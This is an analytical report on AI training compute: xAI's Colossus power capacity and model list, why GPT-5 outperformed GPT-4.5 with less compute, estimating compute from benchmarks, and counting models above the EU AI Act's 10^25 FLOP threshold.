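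The company-wide figures are also higher than Epoch AI's at earlier dates. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's figures of 344 megawatts for Colossus 1 and 239 for Colossus 2 add up to 0.58 gigawatts, while the reported figure is 0.8. The second cluster may already have been in place by then, which would raise the sum to 0.83, but the January image showed too little cooling to run both clusters at full power. It seems more likely that SpaceX's "nameplate" figure includes chips it had installed but could not yet run, or equipment that Epoch AI leaves out. By the end of June the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 gigawatts.

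The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent layer of evidence, because permits and company publications aren't enough alone. That seems right for Colossus 2, where the image disproved the January claim four months before the filing did. However, the study isn't an independent check on Epoch AI's methods, because its author worked on Epoch AI's project and used its information.

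### Who used the chips

Even an exact power figure for Colossus 2 would not show how much computing xAI had for its own models. In May 2026, a month after Musk's post, SpaceX agreed to rent capacity at both sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, although either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Robonomics' *SpaceX* quotes about 325,000 GPUs for the deal, nearly half of the 670,000 chips that Epoch AI attributed to the two sites together.

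Robonomics assumes that Anthropic rented all 230,000 chips at Colossus 1, so the other 95,000 it rented would be at Colossus 2, or 22% of the 440,000 there in June. But The Decoder's tally from SpaceX's filings has only about 100,000 H100s besides the newer chips. If those H100s were all that Colossus 1 held, Anthropic would have rented 225,000 chips at Colossus 2, about half of the total there. The 230,000 figure is more believable, because with only 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, the two sites would have had about 0.6 gigawatts in the spring, far short of the 1.0 that SpaceX reported.

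Cursor, which makes programming software, also uses Colossus 2. SpaceX says the rentals earn money from unused capacity and that it has enough left for its own models. In the second quarter of 2026, one unnamed customer, probably Anthropic, accounted for about $1.52 billion of the AI division's $2.56 billion in revenue. At least part of the growth in the company's power capacity therefore served customers, so Grok's training did not grow in step with it.

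### How much computing a 10-trillion-parameter model needs

Musk's list has 21 trillion parameters in its six language models but gives no active parameters or training tokens. For the 10-trillion model, the usual formula gives these results in FLOP:

| Active parameters | 15 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion (3%, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
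| 1 trillion (10%) | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 6.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 trillion (dense) | 9.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 6.0 × 10²⁷ |

The largest figure is over 200 times the smallest. The bottom row is unlikely because a dense model of this size would be extremely expensive to run. Without that row, the largest figure is still 22 times the smallest.

The middle figure in the top row is about an eighth of the training compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025. So xAI could have trained a 10-trillion-parameter model with much less compute than it used for Grok 3. A larger model on the list could also take less compute to train than a smaller one. If both were trained on 33 trillion tokens, a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would take over three times as much compute as a 10-trillion-parameter model with 3% of its parameters active.

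Given the computing power of Colossus 2, only the very largest runs in the table look implausible, and only if xAI wanted to finish them within a few months. Epoch AI estimates that when Musk posted the list, the site had the computing power of about 556,000 H100s, or 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the whole site would complete the smallest run in 17 hours and the largest in 158 days. At the 17% of the 8-bit peak that DeepSeek achieved with V3, the runs would take a little over twice as long.

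The list as a whole was also feasible on half a gigawatt. If all six language models had 3% of their parameters active and xAI trained each on 33 trillion tokens, the final runs would take the site a little over three days. If all six were dense, they would take 109 days. Musk's exaggeration about power is a reason to take his posts less literally, but it isn't evidence that the list was false.

The low figure may also help explain the Anthropic deal, since a company that needed every chip for seven very large runs would be unlikely to rent out a fifth or more of the site a month later. But SpaceX may simply have wanted the money, and its spare capacity grew quickly that spring.

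### What became of the models

The outcome is clearest for the 1.5-trillion-parameter size. In June, two months after the list, xAI said that Grok V9-Medium had finished training with 1.5 trillion parameters and that it aimed to release the model in the middle of the month, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). This matches one of the two 1.5-trillion variants on the list.

Tech Times adds that V9-Medium was about three times the size of the model xAI then had in service, which implies that the older model had about 500 billion parameters. So neither of the 1-trillion-parameter models had replaced it by early June, although they were the smallest language models on the list and might have been expected to be released first.

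The 6-trillion-parameter model is probably Grok 5, if Musk kept to the size he had announced in November. SpaceX stated in its May filing that Grok 5 was "currently being trained" at Colossus 2. This is stronger evidence than a post, because companies are liable under American securities law for false statements in a registration statement, but SpaceX gave no parameter count in the filing. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the middle of the year, also describes Grok 5 as still in training.

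By July Musk was discussing a model that had not been on the April list. According to Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model*, it had 2 trillion parameters, had completed its initial training, and was due in August. xAI may have started it after April or enlarged one of the smaller models. Either way, xAI's plans changed within about three months, and a forecast of its releases for the year based on the April list would have missed this model.

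Inconsistent names make the models harder to trace. Musk's list gives sizes, xAI's training runs have labels such as V9-Medium, and customers see version numbers such as Grok 4.5 and 4.6. A version number doesn't identify the run behind it, so outsiders need the company to connect the two. They also can't tell whether xAI abandoned a model, delayed it, renamed it or kept it for its own use. This is a particular problem for the 10-trillion model, which attracted the most attention.

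Tests of factual knowledge could roughly check the size xAI states for a released model. Bojie Li's revised method could tell a 1.5-trillion-parameter model from a 6-trillion one most of the time, but it couldn't distinguish between models of 1, 1.5 and 2 trillion, or between 6 and 10 trillion.

### What people forecast from the list

Some of the posts that Band Protocol collected in April treated the 10-trillion figure as a measure of cost or ability. One user estimated that the model cost more than $1.5 billion. At the $14 million per 10²⁵ FLOP used earlier for H100s, $1.5 billion would buy about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A training run would use that much only if the model were dense or the amount of text were enormous. At the same rate, the runs in the table above would cost between $38 million and $8.4 billion, a range so wide that almost any estimate would fall within it, as the user's does.

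The same user thought the model was meant to beat Anthropic, and another expected xAI to have a model on the level of Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable, within months. The comparison seems to have come from the figure of 10 trillion parameters, which Musk had stated for an unfinished model. vc.ru reports the same figure for Mythos as a rumour from people who had read leaked drafts. Anthropic had never stated a size for Mythos and had confirmed only that it was developing its largest model.

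Band Protocol's summary of the posts also mentions a forecast of superintelligence within twelve months, which has until April 2027 to come true. Of the predictions that could be checked sooner, the modest one, that xAI would finish training a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, did best, and xAI did finish it. Musk's prediction of 1.5 gigawatts by April was clearly wrong. His targets have since grown much larger. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report that SpaceX now expects to add about 13 gigawatts in 2027, which they consider possible because they have identified sites for more than 9. They count 3.6 gigawatts as under construction, and satellite images should show fairly soon how much of that gets its cooling.

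## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: from training compute to capability

The people who took xAI's 10 trillion parameters as a sign of ability were relying on the fact that bigger training efforts usually produce better models. OpenAI's 2025 releases were an exception. GPT-5, released in August, was better than GPT-4.5, released in February, but GPT-4.5 very likely took more training compute, according to Epoch AI. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT as for the one before.

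### The two models side by side

The training compute figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are both outside estimates. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed chip numbers and training days for GPT-4.5 that imply 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the chips ran at 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. If Grok 4 took at least the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3, then GPT-5 took at least 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

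Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, also provide a common scale for the two models' results. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and worked out one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark. Some of their results are:

| Model | Reasons at length before answering | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | No | 1.60 |
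| GPT-4o | No | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | No | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 2.09 |
| o1, high setting | Yes | 2.28 |
| o4-mini, high setting | Yes | 2.47 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 2.51 |
| GPT-5, high setting | Yes | 2.65 |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4.5 by 0.56 units, about as much as the best models improved in a year. The units mean little by themselves, so Ho and colleagues converted them into the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Their formula gives about 23 minutes for GPT-4.5 and three hours for GPT-5.

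The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach on a different scale, which Epoch AI fixes by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4.5 would be at roughly 134 to 137, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used as the anchor. At those values, the expected scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are about 8–14% for GPT-4.5 and 72% for GPT-5. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the expected scores are about 28–33% for GPT-4.5 and 59% for GPT-5.

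OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini is a more extreme case than GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, under a tenth of the lowest figure for GPT-4.5, yet it scores well above GPT-4.5 on this scale.

A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at. GPT-4.5 ranks above the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (nicknamed Claude 3.6 Sonnet by users). But Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse than that model at coding and saw this as "a big disaster".

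### How a better model can take less compute

Epoch AI's main explanation is post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to train models to reason at length, and with these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. It warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

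OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments. The model has to work through many practice tasks, and each takes more computation with a larger model. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. This account is plausible, but it is an outsider's reconstruction of OpenAI's reasons.

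The tenfold saving probably doesn't explain the whole 0.56-unit gap in capability between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that, with the training method held fixed, ten times more compute raises capability by about 0.39 units. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to reach GPT-5's level with GPT-4.5's methods, or between 16 and 106 times using the separate estimates for different generations of Meta's Llama models. A tenfold saving accounts for only 0.39 of the 0.56 units, and GPT-5 also used less compute than GPT-4.5.

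Better data and algorithms probably account for some of the rest. GPT-4.5 seems to have finished training in September 2024, so OpenAI had up to eleven months to improve its methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that models generally improve by about 0.3 units a year for a fixed amount of compute. The two gains can't simply be added, because the yearly figure is based partly on reasoning models.

Distillation is another way to get a good model from a small training run. The developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so the smaller model benefits from computation that doesn't appear in its own total. Google has said it distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI notes that Flash therefore implicitly includes Pro's training compute. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If OpenAI also used GPT-4.5 to write training text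 for GPT-5, then whether GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 depends on how much of GPT-4.5's training compute is counted toward GPT-5. Counting all of it would make GPT-5's total larger by definition.

GPT-5 does more computation per answer than GPT-4.5. Each token takes about the same amount of computation, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer does about 21 times as much computation as one that writes only the answer. This extra computation doesn't count as training compute. All nine models that Ho and colleagues list above GPT-4.5 reason before answering, so the 0.56-unit gap is partly due to a difference in computation per answer.

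Epoch AI expected the exception to be short-lived. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training spending in Epoch AI's illustration would grow from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, matching what pre-training once cost. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5.

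### Where compute does predict scores

Benchmark scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so they can't increase steadily with compute forever. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve. A weak model fails nearly every question, and more compute hardly helps. Scores then climb quickly as the model reaches the difficulty of most of the questions, and level off when only the hardest are left. Ho and colleagues write the curve as

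score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how similar the questions are in difficulty. To get from an expected 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

Compute enters through a second formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of the training method. Within one family of models, a developer uses the same method at several sizes, so b stays the same and only compute changes. The developer can therefore use small models to predict how a larger one will perform.

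Different families have different values of b, and possibly of k. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) describes families as varying in how efficiently they convert compute into capabilities. Ho and colleagues found values of k from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2, so tenfold more compute added 0.28 units in the first family and 0.46 in the second.

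Epoch AI found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. The table uses this trend to predict score differences between pairs of models in Epoch AI's data.

| From | To | Compute ratio | Predicted change | Actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.8 | +8 points | +6 | 2 |
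| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | 11 | +12 | +8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large | 1.4 | +2 | −11 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | GPT-4 | 21 | +16 | −9 | 25 |

Four pairs are too few to establish a general error rate, and most of the scores have a standard deviation of two to four points. Still, the errors across families are far larger than those within families, which are about as small as that noise allows. In the last pair, an extreme case, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with 10²⁴ FLOP, while GPT-4 scored 33% with about 2.1 × 10²⁵. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's compute, 8.2 × 10²⁴, is eight times DeepSeek-V2's figure, so uncertainty about that compute doesn't remove the discrepancy.

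Much of the difference comes from release dates. DeepSeek-V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4, and Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, notes that newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute. Epoch AI lists the same compute for two versions of one model, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, but they scored 38% and 45%.

The ECI tests the relation between compute and capability better than any one benchmark, because Epoch AI calculates it from scores alone, without assumptions about compute. It correlates strongly with both training compute and release date, which are hard to separate because developers have used more compute every year. To separate them, Ho and colleagues grouped models whose compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a chosen value, then measured how quickly the best capability in each group rose. The median was 0.4 units a year,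 or roughly 10 to 12 ECI points, and the groups ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units. Among models with equal compute, a year's difference in release date therefore matters about as much as a tenfold difference in compute. These figures understate the full spread in capability at equal compute, because Ho and colleagues tracked only the best models in each group, and most groups had fewer than ten models.

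Even if we knew a model's capability number exactly, our prediction of its score on a particular benchmark would still have some error. Ho and colleagues compared their formula's predictions with actual scores and found a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The formula's predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and too high for several Claude models at recognising places in photographs.

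Post-training also has scaling curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's pass rate as reinforcement learning continues, leaving out the unstable early part. Three numbers set how quickly the pass rate climbs, the compute at which it is halfway up, and the ceiling it approaches. A developer can't make up for a method's low ceiling by adding compute. The predictions are for 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so they show that a run's own progress is predictable, but not that general ability is.

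### From scores back to compute

If compute predicts scores, an analyst can estimate a closed model's training compute from its scores. Epoch AI collects scores for models with known compute, fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, and uses the curve to find the compute that would produce the closed model's score. It then takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks. Because methods improve, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

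Epoch AI tested the method by holding out models whose compute it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

| Hidden | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5x too low |

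The worst estimate was for DeepSeek-V2, the most compute-efficient of the four models. The leading developers, whose models people most want to know about, are probably among the most efficient too, so estimates of their compute will tend to be too high.

For GPT-4.5, the error seems to go the other way. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores, while the middle of the range estimated from chips and training days is about 2.6 × 10²⁶. The factor-of-4 difference is just inside the method's 90% range. Either GPT-4.5 gained less capability from its compute than the models used to draw the curves, or OpenAI didn't use all those chips for the whole period.

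tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* made a similar comparison, with a result more favorable to GPT-4.5. It fitted a trend to the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 and extended it to GPT-4.5, assuming ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it. Both results can be right, because Epoch AI compared GPT-4.5 with models that were at least as efficient as Llama 3, and often more efficient. GPT-4.5 may have been an ordinary model for its size at a time when the best methods were improving quickly.

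Calculating backwards from capability to training compute would fail badly for GPT-5. With GPT-4.5's training method as the baseline, GPT-5's capability implies 28 times GPT-4.5's compute, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI avoids this problem by excluding reasoning models. It also excluded Gemini 2.0 Pro, because it came later than the others and improved methods would have inflated the result. But Epoch AI still counted GPT-4.1 as above 10²⁵ FLOP partly because it performed better than GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 shows how unsafe that inference can be. Epoch AI's other reason is that OpenAI had more hardware by then, but this shows only that OpenAI could have done a larger run.

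An example shows why Epoch AI wants such estimates kept out of studies of compute and scores. Suppose ten models with known compute are typically a factor of 4 away from the curve. An analyst adds ten closed models, estimating their compute from their scores using the curve. The new points therefore fall exactly on the curve, and the typical scatter across all twenty shrinks to a factor of 2.7. The relation looks much tighter, although the analyst has learned nothing about the closed models' compute. The added models also can't provide evidence against the curve, because even if one had really taken a tenth of its estimated compute, its point would be in the same place.

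### How quickly a compute figure goes out of date

As training methods improve, a developer needs less compute to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the amount falls about 6-fold a year, but they think anything from 1x (no improvement) to 50x is possible. Their estimate depends heavily on k. A low k means that compute adds little to capability, so better methods must account for most of the improvement. The low k of the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x a year, while the higher k values of the first two Llama families give 4x and 5x. Fitting k to all models at once gives 2.7x to 3.5x, but that is probably too low, because it attributes some of the gains from newer methods to compute. Other estimates are as high as 16x to 60x.

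The disagreement grows quickly because the yearly gains compound. The table shows how much training compute a capability that once required 10²⁵ FLOP would require two years later. The last column gives the number of H100s that could do the training in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Yearly gain | Gain over two years | FLOP needed | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 10²⁵ | 3,250 |
| 3x | 9x | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
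| 6x | 36x | 2.8 × 10²³ | 90 |
| 16x | 256x | 3.9 × 10²² | 13 |
| 50x | 2,500x | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 1 or 2 |
| 60x | 3,600x | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1 |

The rates in the bottom rows are hard to believe as a general rule, because they would let one person with a single chip match a model that needed thousands of chips two years before. Such rates might hold for a short time, or for a developer who distils a larger model. DeepSeek-V2 beat GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond with 1/21 of the compute after 14 months, a rate of at least 14x a year, but that is one benchmark and one unusually efficient model. Ho and colleagues also looked directly for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. They found yearly rates from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x, but consider this method unreliable because it rests on so few models.

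The best model that can be trained with a fixed amount of compute also becomes more capable each year. At 0.3 units a year, the gain over two years is about 0.6 units, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues consider yearly rates from 0.1 to 0.5 plausible, which puts the two-year gain between 0.2 and 1.0 units.

### The model and the system in use

Training compute describes only the model, but users work with a system that also includes a harness and a running budget. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, reported two scores for the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's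 own features for managing the model's context.

The training compute was the same in both cases, so no formula based on training compute could have predicted the difference in scores. The lower score is better for comparing models from different developers, while the higher is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's tools could get from Astra on similar tasks.

The amount of compute used to run a model can have effects just as large. A system that solves a task on one attempt in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The extra attempts help only if the user can recognise the right answer, as a programmer can by running the code. Ho and colleagues used the best score when a model had several results from different test settings, so their capability numbers tend to reflect what a model can do under favourable conditions.

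Higher ECI scores don't necessarily mean better performance in a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave some of its own work to six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met its standard for an employee. A model that ranks high overall also doesn't necessarily lead in every field. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

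### Compute as a proxy for regulators

Some regulators use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, as the European Union does with its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The strongest reason to do so is that developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before there is a model to test, because they have to reserve chips in advance. OpenAI probably started training GPT-4.5 in May 2024 and released it nine months later. A regulator with a compute rule could have known about the model for most of that time.

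Supporters also argue that large runs are hard to hide. This is true of a run like GPT-4.5's, which took tens of thousands of chips at a site that analysts could examine in satellite images, but a run at 10²⁵ FLOP is easier to hide because it needs only about 3,250 H100s for 90 days. Those chips and their servers would draw less than 5 megawatts, about half a percent of what Colossus 2 can supply, so a regulator would have to find the run in the records of the developer or its cloud provider. Supporters can reply that the records exist, since somebody has to pay for seven million chip-hours, but the rule would then depend on honest record-keeping or on audits.

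GPT-5 complicates the correlation between training compute and capability. If it took around 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold at that level could have caught GPT-4.5 and missed its more capable successor. Both models are well above 10²⁵, so a threshold there would still separate them from small models, but it would probably miss o4-mini, which outscores GPT-4.5. A regulator could still ask about o4-mini, since OpenAI's larger models would already make the company subject to the rule, but only if the rule places duties on companies as well as on individual models. Even then, the rule would not cover a newcomer whose only model is small and efficient.

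Critics also object that any fixed threshold goes out of date. Supporters reply that regulators can change it, but whether it should rise or fall depends on the rule's purpose. A rule meant to catch every model with some dangerous ability would have to lower its threshold about 6-fold a year, by the central estimate. After two years it would cover runs on 90 chips, which many universities and small companies could afford. A rule meant to cover the most advanced models, whose abilities nobody has yet explored, can raise its threshold as developers use more compute. Falling compute requirements are therefore a serious objection to the first kind of rule but a much weaker one to the second.

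Distillation and reasoning make it unclear which compute to count. A regulator could add the compute used to generate a model's training data, or to train any larger model that supplied the data. But the larger model may belong to another company, as it would if MiniMax trained its models on exchanges with Claude. Neither company could then report the full total. The compute used per answer is even harder to include, because users decide how much to use after the model is released.

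Regulators could instead set thresholds by measured capability. There is only weak evidence so far for the common worry that developers would train for the tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that developers advertise with ones they don't, and estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the advertised ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But developers would have a stronger reason to manage their scores if legal duties depended on them, and the incentive would be to score low. The regulator would also have to choose a harness and a running budget. A rule that applied above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered GPT-6 Astra with one harness but not the other.

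Training compute is easier to define than capability and available sooner, so it's a reasonable way to choose which models to test. It's a poor substitute for the tests because, as a guide to a model's ability, it can be off by a factor of ten or more, even before anyone has built a harness for the model.

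## The EU's compute threshold: counting models, released and unreleased

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Public counts and forecasts of these models come from outsiders, who can count only the models they know about.

### What the Act requires

The extra duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, generally treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can produce language, images or video. The Act classifies such a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold, but it was still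 in place in July 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the second condition will usually apply first. Even if it didn't, a run the size of GPT-4.5's, at about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP over four months, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in its first week. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification has to include the compute estimate and the method behind it.

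The developer can use the same notification to rebut the presumption, usually by arguing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end when the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold, so a developer gains nothing by ignoring them while it waits for a decision.

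Old or inefficient models have the best case for a rebuttal. GPT-4's training probably used about twice the threshold compute, but the model is now far less capable than the leading ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and might do so for a small but capable model like o4-mini. The number of models with extra duties could therefore be higher or lower than the number above 10²⁵ FLOP.

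Very little of this information becomes public. Developers have to document a model's design, computing resources and energy use, but they give those documents to the Commission's AI Office only when it asks. They must publish a summary of the training data, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI seven months after the duty began.

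The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received requests about missing summaries. Other developers, which the Commission didn't name, received questions about safety and security.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one yet. Article 52 doesn't require the list to include compute figures, so even a complete list might not show how far above the threshold each model was.

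### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI's count of 33 models in mid-2025 is the most detailed substitute. Epoch AI looked for candidates among recent releases from companies with enough chips, the most-downloaded open models, and leaderboard models that scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring model known to be above 10²⁵ FLOP. This search would tend to miss a large model with poor scores from a little-known developer.

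The 33 models rest on very different evidence:

| Basis for including the model | Number | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reported the compute | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Parameters and training tokens | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Nemotron-4 340B, Doubao-pro, GLM-4, Pangu Ultra, Aramco Metabrain |
| Chips and training time | 3 | GPT-4, Grok-2, Grok-3 |
| Training cost | 2 | Mistral Large, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
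| Benchmark scores | 7 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| Mixed evidence, or comparison with another model | 5 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2, Inflection-2.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| No compute estimate, but good performance and a developer with enough chips | 8 | GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 |

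Only the eight models in the first two rows have a compute figure that the developer reported or that can be calculated from the model's size and training data. One of the eight, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Epoch AI could include it because Meta had announced it, so the list covers publicly disclosed models, whether or not they have been released.

Several models are so close to the threshold that a modest error in estimating their compute could put them on the wrong side of it. Epoch AI estimates Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its training cost and one cloud provider's prices. If that estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, the true value could be from 3.7 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and there is about a 44% chance that the model is below the threshold.

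Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and isn't on the list. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on the model, it got an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Alibaba had kept the model's size and training data secret, Epoch AI would probably have counted it. The method also overestimated the compute for Llama 3 70B, giving 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10²⁴. These were the only two test models between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the method wrongly put both above 10²⁵. Seven of the 33 models are on the list because of this method.

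Even with good disclosure, it may be unclear whether a model exceeds the threshold. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released after the count, the usual formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the threshold. But the formula leaves out the attention computation, which added about 12% for DeepSeek-V3, and all post-training. V4-Pro is therefore probably above the threshold, though nobody outside DeepSeek can be sure.

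If every estimate that Epoch AI calls "low-precision" were 3x too high, eight models would drop off the list, leaving 25. If all 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out were above the threshold, the count would be 55. Neither extreme is likely. With independent errors of up to 3x at 90% confidence, only about two of the eight would be below the threshold. But errors from the benchmark method may not be independent. If that method overestimates leading developers' compute by 2x, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would both drop off the list.

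Epoch AI's list also differs from the set of models the Act covers. It includes Chinese models whose developers may not offer them in Europe. It counts a model once, however many modified versions exist. The Commission similarly treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold by itself.

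The count rose from 4 at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later and 33 by mid-2025. It predates Grok 4, GPT-5 and later models, so it is now well out of date.

### Forecasts to 2028

The projection of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Its two researchers, Kumar and Manning, start with all the computing used for AI and work down to individual models:

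1. They assume that total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, serving users and other work.
3. They assume that the year's largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
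4. They divide the training compute among sizes of model in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total. About 90% therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
5. They draw models at random from each size range until its compute runs out, then count how many are above each threshold.

The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year across 1,000 runs of this simulation, with the 90% interval in brackets.

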